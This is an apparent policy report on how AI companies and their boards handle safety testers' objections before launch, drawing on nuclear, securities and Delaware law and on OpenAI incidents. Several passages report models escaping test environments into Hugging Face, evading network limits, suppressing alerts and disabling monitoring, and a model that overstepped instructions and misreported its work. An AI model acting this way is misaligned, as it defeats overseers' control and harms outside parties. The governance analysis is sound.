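Eight days is a long time just before a launch, so the company needs a rule for what happens to the model while an objection is being decided. The rule can let the release go ahead unless someone with authority stops it, or make it wait until someone with authority approves it. A hold is a rule that makes training, internal use or release wait until someone has ruled on the objection.

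Without a hold, any delay in answering an objection helps the people who want to launch. A hold makes that delay cost the company money, which gives executives a reason to reach the committee quickly. It also shifts the burden of proof, which fell on Thiokol's engineers when they objected to the Challenger launch in 1986. Someone has to sign that the evidence is good enough, so the tester doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous.

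OpenAI's 2025 framework, by contrast, lets leadership decide without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group. The fear behind this is reasonable, because a tester who dislikes the company's direction could object before every launch, and competitors would gain from each delay.

Only the head of safety should be able to start a hold on a release, and only over a conclusion that the safety framework requires. The chief executive's decision should end the hold unless the head of safety appeals to the board committee. If everyone answers on time, an objection raised eight days before a launch can delay it only if someone with authority agrees that the model needs more work.

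Whether a hold is worth its cost depends on the cost of the delay, *C*, the harm that a flaw would do, *H*, and the chance *p* that the extra testing prevents that harm. The hold pays for itself if

*p* > *C* / *H*

Suppose a five-day delay costs $100 million. OpenAI counts hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as severe harm. If *H* is $200 billion, the hold is worthwhile when *p* is above 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. For a flaw that would do $500 million of damage, *p* would have to be above 20%. Nobody can measure *p* this precisely, but holds make sense for catastrophic risks and not for every complaint about a model because the thresholds are so far apart. Executives resist holds because the company pays the full cost of the delay, while much of the harm would fall on other people.

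A hold on release does not stop a dangerous test that is already running, and even one day is too long to let such a test continue. OpenAI adopted a much faster rule after its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that when the most severe alerts go off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, doubt about whether an alert was real had allowed the test to continue.

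OpenAI may already have failed to follow this rule. On 20 September, a model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It isn't clear whether OpenAI classed that alert as one of the most severe.

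### Ten days requested, three granted

Suppose a red team receives a model on 1 June and the company plans to release it on 15 June. The team asks for ten days to make 3,000 attempts at getting past the safeguards. The head of research allows three days, enough for 900 attempts, because the launch team needs the chips. If the safeguards fail once in 1,000 attempts on average, the team has a 59% chance of seeing a failure in 900 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000.

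The leader of the red team writes an objection the same day:

> You have cut the safeguard test from ten days to three. In three days, we can show only that the safeguards fail on fewer than 1 in 300 attempts, but our framework requires fewer than 1 in 1,000. Seven more days would be enough to test for that. Please tell us by tomorrow whether we can have them.

The head of research refuses on 2 June. On 3 June the head of safety supports the team, and on 5 June the review committee recommends allowing the other seven days of testing. On 6 June the chief executive decides to keep the launch date and the shorter test, so the head of safety appeals to the board committee. By then the testers have finished their 900 attempts without a failure, and the launch team has the chips.

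| Date | Release goes ahead unless someone stops it | Release waits for approval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June | The committee's chair can't find a time that suits everyone and puts the matter on the agenda for 17 June | The chief executive can't launch without an answer and presses the chair to call a meeting |
| 9 June | The deadline passes | The directors hear both sides and order seven more days of testing |
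| 15 June | The company releases the model after 900 attempts | Testing continues |
| 16 June | The model is in public use | The testers complete 3,000 attempts |
| 17 June | The directors discuss a model that is already public | Reviewers read the results |
| 18 June | | The company releases the model, three days late, if the testers saw no failures |

The directors in the right-hand column could also have accepted the weaker evidence on 9 June, and the model would have come out on time. In the left-hand column, the red team lost because of the schedule, without any director making a decision.

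The least disruptive outcome would have been for the head of research to agree on 2 June. The team could then have tested without a break until 11 June and had four days left to read the results. A head of research who knows that refusing may delay the launch has a good reason to look for spare chips.

If the last 2,100 attempts also go well, the company will have lost three days to the hold and found no problem. It will still have learned that the safeguards fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts, which its own framework required it to show.

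### The rule for lawyers

American lawyers who represent listed companies before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have to escalate evidence of serious wrongdoing inside the company. Congress ordered the rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. According to the SEC, a lawyer with evidence of a material violation of securities law, or of a breach of duty to the company, must take it to the chief legal officer or the chief executive. If they don't respond appropriately, the lawyer must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors, or the full board. A lawyer who reasonably believes that telling the executives would be futile can go straight to the directors.

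Suspicion alone doesn't trigger the duty. According to GlobalCapital's *Derivatives, Issuers & Counsel*, the evidence must be credible, and it must be unreasonable for a prudent and competent lawyer not to conclude that a violation is reasonably likely. The chief legal officer then has to look into it.

Unlike many complaints procedures, the rule also defines what counts as an answer. Unless there was no violation, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires the company to take suitable steps to stop, prevent or remedy it, or to have a lawyer review the evidence with the directors' consent. A lawyer who doesn't get such an answer within a reasonable time must explain to the executives and directors why the response falls short, according to the text on CustomsMobile. A lawyer who believes the company dismissed them for reporting may tell the board.

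Companies can also set up a standing committee for these reports. It must include a member of the audit committee and at least two other directors whom the company doesn't employ, and have written procedures for receiving reports in confidence. An AI company's board safety committee could handle testers' reports in the same way.

The lawyers' reporting rule would suit a safety team if the company replaced "material violation" with something testers can recognise, such as a release that relies on a conclusion the evidence doesn't support. But some parts aren't worth copying. "Reasonable time" is too vague when a launch is two weeks away, and the rule doesn't require a transaction to wait while the lawyer reports to more senior people. Once a junior lawyer has told a supervisor, the duty to report further passes to the supervisor. That protects the junior, but it lets a supervisor stop an objection,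 as happened before the Challenger launch. A junior tester should at least receive a copy of whatever the supervisor sends up.

### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

Engineers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, often disagree about whether something is safe. They have one formal process for objecting before a decision and another for challenging it afterwards.

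An engineer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who disagrees with a draft document can file a non-concurrence. The form has separate sections for the employee's view, the supervisor's view, and the agency's evaluation and final position. The NRC says staff can attach the form to the draft as it moves up for approval, so the person who signs the document also receives the objection. At the end, the employee records whether they now agree and whether they want the form made public. On one completed form, about licensing a new kind of reactor, the employee asked for publication. An AI company could attach objections to release recommendations in the same way at almost no expense.

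A differing professional opinion challenges a position the agency has already adopted. The NRC (2023) directive lets any employee or contractor file one after informal discussion fails. A panel of colleagues who know the subject reviews it, and the person who filed it has a say in setting up the panel. A senior manager then decides, gives written reasons and sets dates for any follow-up. The employee can appeal to the agency's top executive or, for some offices, to the commissioners themselves. The directive forbids reprisals.

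The procedure's weakness was that it was slow. The 2023 directive allowed 135 business days for a decision and another 77 for an appeal, about ten months in total. Several AI models could come out in that time. Senior officials could act sooner if the matter seemed to affect public safety immediately, but the ordinary timetable was designed for nuclear plants, which would normally still be there a year later.

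In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cut its target for deciding on an objection to between 11 and 21 business days. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), staff now rank each objection by its importance for safety, check whether the agency has dealt with the same point before, and work on nothing else until they finish. Two trials of the new procedure for non-concurrences took an average of 7.5 business days, compared with 59 historically.

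Ranking objections is the most important source of the savings, but it is also the riskiest part to copy, because a manager who ranks an objection as minor has already partly decided it. The NRC also made the changes under political pressure to license plants faster. An AI company could more safely copy the rule that reviewers work on nothing else. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said that the reviews would be just as thorough, but two trials are too few to tell whether they are.

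### How often an objection changes the decision

No published figure gives the share of differing professional opinions that changed a decision, but several reviews give partial evidence. In *Review of the NRC's Differing Professional Views and Opinions Program*, Fitzgerald, Boger and colleagues (2002) checked all 47 objections filed since 1994 for employees who deserved recognition but hadn't received it. They found seven, two of whom had changed regulatory decisions.

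That makes at least two in 47, or about 4%. The true share may well be higher, because another six people had already received adequate recognition and the review doesn't cover what their objections changed.

Later figures are more encouraging but harder to interpret. The NRC (2006) accepted nine opinions between May 2004 and the end of 2005 and closed two of them, both of which led to better procedures. In one of the two, the panel found that the staff's original review of a plant's pipework had been appropriate, so a count of reversed decisions would miss the improvement in how the agency handled similar cases.

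In the ten or so years to 2014, NRC employees filed 28 opinions, and the agency had decided 24 of them by then. The NRC (2014) surveyed the 12 people who had filed one and still worked there. Nine replied, and seven of them said the process had added value to the final decision. People who had left, perhaps because of how the agency treated them, weren't in the survey.

The agency itself didn't have much better evidence. In 2018, Harrison collected more than 400 complaints about the two procedures and checked them against the tracking records. Harrison could confirm from the records that cases took too long, but couldn't use them to test the other complaints. An AI company that sets up a procedure for objections should record from the start what each objector asked for, what the company decided, and whether it carried out the decision.

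Upholding an objection doesn't guarantee that the mistake will be corrected. In April 2018, in a case involving the Cooper nuclear plant, a panel confirmed that an objector was right about mistakes by a regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* (2018) found no evidence nearly four months later that the office had corrected them. The group is a long-standing critic of the NRC, and the office may have acted without publishing anything.

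Some objectors also suffered for speaking up, or believed they had. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reported a survey in which 75% of participants said they had received poor performance reviews after filing a non-concurrence. In a later survey, every respondent who had used the opinion procedure felt excluded from work and passed over for promotion, according to Utility Dive. People with a grievance may be more likely to answer such surveys, so these figures probably overstate how common retaliation was. The figures still matter because colleagues hear about them. In the agency-wide survey the NRC reported in 2014, 18% of employees worried that using the procedure could affect their careers, and another 46% weren't sure.

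Harrison's interviewees largely agreed that the NRC would keep these procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff should have a formal way to get an answer. That is a fair reason for a regulator, but a safety team that wants more time to test a model needs the decision to change. The NRC's experience suggests that a fair hearing will often not be enough to change it.

### What AI developers promise their staff

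OpenAI publishes more than most of its competitors about how employees can raise concerns. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of AI developers, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, OpenAI supplied a public policy. Google pointed to its public code of conduct and several internal policies. Anthropic had a policy that wasn't public and expected to share more soon. Drew reports in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that when OpenAI later updated its policy, Anthropic had already taken similar steps.

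OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) covers the disputes a tester is likely to have. Its examples of safety concerns include failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, gaps in red-teaming and weak monitoring. The company prefers staff to raise these in ordinary meetings, but they can also go to the Compliance team at any time or use an anonymous hotline that OpenAI opened in April 2024. California law now requires large developers to have an anonymous channel.

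Compliance then consults specialists. It can conclude that the right people are already dealing with the matter, or pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". OpenAI says the process is meant to check that the right people are deciding with enough information, and is not a formal investigation.

This process offers little help to a tester whose launch is two weeks away. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but it sets no such targets for safety concerns. It doesn't guarantee that an objection will reach the board committee, and it doesn't have to pause anything while the objection is reviewed. If the chief executive shortened a test after hearing all the facts, Compliance could close the case because the right person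 had decided with enough information.

OpenAI classes an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, so an employee who can point to a broken rule gets the 30-day update. An employee who thinks a test is too short but can't name a rule it breaks doesn't get the update. A signed test plan would help in that case if the company's policies made it binding.

OpenAI is right that safety disputes are hard for an outsider to settle, and a compliance officer who had to rule on every technical disagreement would often get it wrong. But that is a reason to send disputes quickly to people who understand them, with a deadline for the answer.

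The policy also forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, warns that internal policies like this rarely create rights that an employee can enforce. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, in which over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. Most people report to their employer first, so that figure doesn't show that reporting internally is more dangerous than going outside. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal for developers to publish their policies, expects most warnings about AI to be raised internally first too, and says that current and former AI employees had asked for an anonymous route to the board. Reports to OpenAI's hotline go to Compliance, which decides whether to pass them to the board.

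### Two warnings at OpenAI

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, The New York Times, late September 2026) reports that two employees e-mailed top executives months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. They said the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the text carried by DT Next, the executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no protections. A spokesperson answered that OpenAI took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them.

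The company's own investigation largely supports the two employees. OpenAI already had software that read its models' reasoning and flagged dangerous plans, but it wasn't running on the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI found that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That version includes improvements based on the incident, so the version available in the spring might have done worse.

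Information also failed to pass between teams lower in the company. In May, one team saw an agent using an improvised message board, but the people who led the response to a related outage on 5 July didn't know about it. They rebuilt the affected software, which happened to wipe the board, and let the cybersecurity tests resume.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the alert of 27 June, after which on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers two weeks later, on 11 July. An eight-day procedure would have had time to reach the board committee if someone had objected on the day of the alert. The NRC's new procedure, which takes at least 11 business days, would have finished too late.

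In September, OpenAI acted on its safety team's findings and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The team had found that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe. It was also less reliable in describing what it had done, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Astra was better than its predecessors at persisting, but Jain told CBS News that a model that gives up less easily is also more likely to overstep its instructions. OpenAI said it would investigate what had gone wrong.

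| | Monitoring of tests | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| What staff found | Too little monitoring of models under test | A model that overstepped its instructions and misreported its work |
| Evidence | A missing safeguard, with no known damage yet | Results from the company's own tests |
| What was at stake for the company | Finishing tests in time for planned releases | A launch planned for October |
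| Outcome | No added protection, according to the employees | No release |
| Not public | Which executives replied, and whether the warning reached the Safety Advisory Group or the directors | Who made the decision, and whether anyone had to escalate |

The evidence probably explains part of the difference. The employees could point only to something the company wasn't doing, while the researchers had examples of a model misbehaving. Executives find it much easier to act on examples, but weak monitoring makes examples harder to find, so anyone who warns about it starts at a disadvantage.

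OpenAI also holds releases to a stricter standard than its own tests. *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, published by Israel National News, quotes a statement in which Jain said that development has to be safe inside the company too, but "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". The e-mailed warning was about tests that customers would never see. The breach showed that such tests can also harm outsiders, and an Anthropic spokesperson has since said the same of unreleased models, according to Daily Sabah.

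Timing and OpenAI's product range complicate the comparison. The same researchers might have lost the argument in April, even with the same results. By September, OpenAI had been through the breach and a summer of bad publicity, and Altman had endorsed a call for the industry to slow down. The company also had other GPT-6 models on sale and more about to come out, so withholding one hurt it less than it would have hurt a company with a single product.

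Astra may not be a case of escalation. If Jain recommended against the release and the chief executive agreed at once, nobody had to bypass a superior. The two cases would then show that OpenAI responds to a failed test, but not what happens when a tester and an executive disagree. OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing the e-mails' dates and recipients and naming the person or committee that decided against Astra.

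## What a board must do when an objection reaches it

By the time an objection reaches the board, several executives have already rejected it. The directors usually know less about the model than any of those executives, and most have other jobs. Under the eight-day procedure, they have three days to decide whether the release goes ahead. The material they receive on the first day largely determines whether they can judge the dispute themselves or must rely on whichever side they trust more.

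### What the directors need

The directors need the testers' original report as well as management's summary, because management can accurately write that the team found no failures and leave out how few attempts it made. With the report, the directors should receive the signed test plan, the record of changes and each executive's written reply.

The directors should then meet the testers without management present, and afterwards hear from the executive who cut the test. The executive may know something the testers don't, such as that another team ran nearly the same test a month earlier. A director with no technical background can still ask the testers what they would learn from another week of testing, and ask the executive which result would have changed the launch date.

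The committee also needs a technical adviser whom it chooses and pays itself. Finding a specialist, checking for conflicts and arranging access takes longer than three days, so the committee should have someone on retainer. OpenAI's committee can do some of the technical reading itself, because Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are specialists. Anthropic's board would rely more on an adviser, because most of its outside directors come from business. Delaware law generally protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert they chose with reasonable care, but the directors still have to make the decision themselves.

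Time is the hardest of these to provide, because unless the launch is on hold, it gets closer while the directors read. The committee can save some time by letting a minimum number of members meet by video at a day's notice, so that a launch doesn't go ahead just because the chair was too busy to meet.

### Four possible decisions

| Decision | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Uphold the restriction | The remaining evidence still supports everything the safety framework requires | If the directors are wrong, they have approved the release themselves |
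| Lift it | The missing test could change the decision, and the team can finish it soon | Another project loses people or chips |
| Impose a hold | The directors can't judge yet, and a mistake would be hard to reverse | Every day costs money |
| Order an outside review | The directors doubt the competence or honesty of one side | It takes weeks and exposes secrets |

Some of these measures work only in combination. An outside review is of little use if the company releases the model before the reviewers finish, so it normally also needs a hold on the release. The hold needs an end date, or the directors will face growing pressure to drop it before they have learned anything. Lifting a restriction achieves little if the promised chips arrive a week late, so someone has to tell the committee whether they came.

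Directors will sometimes be right to uphold a restriction. If a committee always sided with the testers, executives would be encouraged to settle disputes before the committee heard about them.

The written decision should state what was in dispute, what the directors read, whom they heard, and what evidence they didn't have. It then gives the decision with reasons, any conditions, and the date on which the committee will check them. If the model goes out on weaker evidence, the decision names the risk and the people accepting it. Directors who disagree add their reasons. For the red team that asked for ten days and got three, it might read:

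> We read the red team's full report and met the team alone on 8 June, then heard the head of research. After 900 attempts without a failure, we can say only that the safeguards fail on fewer than 1 in 300 attempts, and our framework requires fewer than 1 in 1,000. The team will have seven more days to test from 10 June, and the release will wait for the result. The head of safety will report to us on 17 June. One director dissents because the previous model passed the same test.

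The board should give both the testers and the executives a copy of its written record of how it considered the objection. A company lawyer may advise the directors to write down as little as possible, because a court could order them to hand over what they wrote. That worry is reasonable, but directors with no record will struggle to show that they considered the objection at all.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

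On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Helen Toner, one of the four, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that this made it almost impossible for directors to know how well those processes worked.

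*The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, describes one such case. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found approval for only one. If Hagey's account is right, she caught a discrepancy that a director relying on the briefing could easily have missed.

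Altman said in 2024 that he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust and found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety. It concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal and faulted the old board for acting without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

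These accounts can be reconciled, because the directors could have distrusted what Altman told them about safety reviews without thinking any particular product was dangerous. OpenAI never published the full WilmerHale report, so outsiders can't see how the firm assessed the complaints about those reviews.

Ilya Sutskever, another of the four directors, testified under oath in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever admitted he hadn't checked some of it with the other people involved. He had kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also thought the process had been rushed, partly because the board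 was inexperienced.

Giving the executive a hearing is courteous but risky, as Sutskever feared, because warning Altman would have given him time to organise against the directors. But the directors ended up defending a drastic decision with evidence they had only partly checked, and they never properly explained the decision to the staff.

### Using a power that staff and investors oppose

The directors had full legal authority to dismiss Altman, and OpenAI's investors had no vote, but he was back within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever himself, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Of the four directors who had voted against Altman, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

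A board can dismiss a chief executive, but it can't make anyone work for the successor. This weakens the threat of dismissal, which a board would otherwise rely on if executives ignored its safety decisions.

Delaying a release is much less disruptive than firing a chief executive. Nobody loses a job, and employees who disagree can expect to launch the model a little later. Kolter has testified that his committee at OpenAI formally asked for a delay twice, and neither request caused a public revolt. Explaining the decision also helps, because in 2023 employees heard a vague accusation and had to guess what it meant. A board could also agree on the rules for a delay with its main investors before it needs one, so that they can't treat the first delay as an attack on the company.

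Nobody knows whether this would be enough for a long pause in training, which could cost an AI company billions of dollars and send its researchers to competitors. Opposition might then resemble what it was in 2023. Directors would need outside support, which in the United States would have to come mainly from courts and state attorneys general.

### Caremark, Blue Bell and Boeing

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts have decided most of the important cases on how directors must oversee a company. Shareholders bring these cases on the company's behalf. If they win, the directors or their insurers pay the company, so people injured by its products get nothing from the suit.

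The duty takes its name from Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after a criminal investigation into payments to doctors who sent it patients. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. The Delaware Court of Chancery approved a modest settlement in 1996, because Caremark's board had a system for supervising compliance and the claims against the directors looked weak. But the judge wrote that directors could be liable for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight. He also called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law to win on.

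Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed in 2006 that directors breach their duty if they never try to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore it. Directors have wide discretion over the system's design, the law firm Skadden (2019) explains, but they must "make a good faith effort — i.e., try".

Listeria in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream killed three people in 2015, and the company had to recall everything it had made, close its plants and lay off over a third of its workforce, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court let the case, *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, proceed. It stressed that Blue Bell made a single product and depended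 on customers' confidence that it was safe.

Blue Bell's directors argued that the company had followed the federal food regulator's rules. The court said that following those rules did not show the board itself was monitoring anything, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher. An AI company's directors should therefore not assume that publishing the safety reports a state requires would protect them.

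Boeing's directors faced a similar case after the two 737 MAX crashes. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the directors didn't discuss it regularly, and that employees' complaints had no established way to reach the board. In *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss most of the case. The D&O Diary (2021), a blog on directors' liability, notes that the shareholders had sufficiently alleged both the lack of a safety system before the first crash and the board's disregard of warning signs between the two crashes.

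The directors settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. Insurers paid, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson for the engineers who certify its aircraft on the government's behalf, giving them a new way to raise the kind of warning the board had missed.

In both cases, the court decided only that the shareholders' allegations, if true, were strong enough for the case to continue. Morris James' *Delaware Supreme Court Revives Fiduciary Duty Claims in Derivative Lawsuit* calls the bar for such claims high but "not insurmountable". Shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. Directors who read an objection, hear both sides and then release a dangerous model have made a bad decision, but they have probably met their duty. The law therefore gives boards a much stronger reason to adopt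 a procedure for objections than to decide them well.

Delaware's courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for business risks when the company broke no law. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages. A company that releases a poorly tested model may have done nothing illegal either. But California's frontier AI law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A tester who writes "this release breaks section 4 of our framework" is therefore warning the directors about possible lawbreaking, and ignoring that would expose them to more legal risk than ignoring a general worry about quality.

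Drawing on the Boeing ruling, the law firm Weil Gotshal advised directors to document their safety oversight in a form they can show to shareholders who demand the company's records (*Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). In 2025, Delaware narrowed those demands largely to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. If an objection appears in neither, a judge may reasonably infer that the board never discussed it.

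### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which have a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. Their directors have the same duty of oversight that Blue Bell's directors had. No court has applied that duty to an AI developer's testing, but the comparison is fairly close because, like Blue Bell, they depend heavily on one kind of product that can hurt people if unsafe.

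Directors of a public benefit corporation must also balance the shareholders' financial interests against the public purpose and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This legally allows a board to delay a profitable model, but the public has little power to require a delay, because only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares. A hospital that lost its records to a runaway model couldn't use this law against Anthropic's directors, though it might be able to sue the company for damages.

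OpenAI's safety committee is in a different legal position because it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with no shareholders. Delaware's attorney general acts for a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state. OpenAI had to satisfy both attorneys general before it could restructure in October 2025.

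### What the attorneys general required of OpenAI

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that OpenAI signed with California requires directors of OpenAI Group to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security issues, which is stricter than the ordinary balancing rule. Delaware obtained similar commitments. The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model is below every risk threshold in OpenAI's own framework, so executives can't defeat an objection just by showing that the model passed.

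Two of California's terms have received less attention but could matter more to a tester. The Foundation and the company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. That sounds stronger than a power to step in afterwards. The memorandum doesn't specify whether a release must wait for approval or can proceed unless the committee objects, so that depends on the contract's wording. OpenAI must give the contract to the attorney general.

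The company must also provide the Foundation, free of charge, with the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to employees, research and models. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Kolter's committee has no known staff, but this clause appears to let the Foundation lend it a few of the company's engineers or give its members time with the testers. Those engineers would still depend on the company for their careers, so the committee would do better to use them alongside an independent adviser.

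The remaining terms mostly help the state keep watch:

- Senior people at the company meet the attorney general's office quarterly, and members of one of the Foundation's board committees are available twice a year.
- The Foundation gives advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority, and at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission.
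- Directors who sit on both boards take yearly training on their duties to each.
- The attorney general can hire experts to review those major transactions, at the Foundation's expense.

Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. These terms don't give OpenAI employees a right to enforce them, so a tester whose objection the committee ignored would have to persuade an attorney general to act.

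Critics doubted from the start that the Foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The two delays Kolter described are some evidence against his view, though OpenAI hasn't explained how long they lasted or who wanted them. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, charitable and civic groups asked California to revisit the agreement. According to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the groups argued that evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit pointed to governance failures at OpenAI.

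The attorneys general of California and Delaware had both promised to watch the company. Not For Private Gain, in its review of the deal, quoted Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, as saying that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", but California went to court first.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The Foundation is the nonprofit whose directors have the power to stop unsafe work.

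The state alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models it was testing were dangerous and tested them in an environment they could escape. It also accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies and misleading the public about how carefully it tested.

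OpenAI told the California attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were attacks on other organisations, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). In one of the more serious incidents the state describes, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. In another, models took non-public data from Australian government websites. Attorney General Rob Bonta also cites OpenAI's own early October report that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

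Much of the complaint is about access to information. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in the autumn, and it alleges that the company replied with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". If that is true, even a state with subpoena power and a signed agreement has had trouble learning what happened in OpenAI's tests, and part-time directors who rely on executives for information could easily have the same trouble.

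The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in law means conduct that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. The state does not sue for breach of the 2025 memorandum, so the suit may not settle what that agreement requires of the safety committee.

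California is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices, restore money it gained unfairly, and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement to a customer as a violation, but the court-ordered changes would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

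OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News, for *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently on the problem since July and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. According to the Associated Press, this work included technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to spend significantly more on stopping misbehaving models quickly, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

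OpenAI is right that other developers have had similar incidents, and Anthropic disclosed breaches of its own in July. Those incidents may be a good argument for industry-wide rules. They are a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI's testing did not match what it told the public, because that claim depends on what OpenAI knew and promised.

No court has yet ruled on any of this. On 22 November, Bonta repeated that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath. It could then establish whether the two employees' e-mailed warnings about monitoring reached the Safety and Security Committee and, if so, what the directors did.

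## Reporting outside the company and protection against dismissal

If a company does not act on an employee's warning, the employee may consider reporting the problem to someone outside. The law sometimes forbids the employer to punish them for such a report, which lawyers then call a protected disclosure. Whether a report qualifies depends on who makes it, what danger or wrongdoing it describes and who receives it. An employee whose report does not qualify can lose their job and have no legal remedy.

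### When to go outside, and to whom

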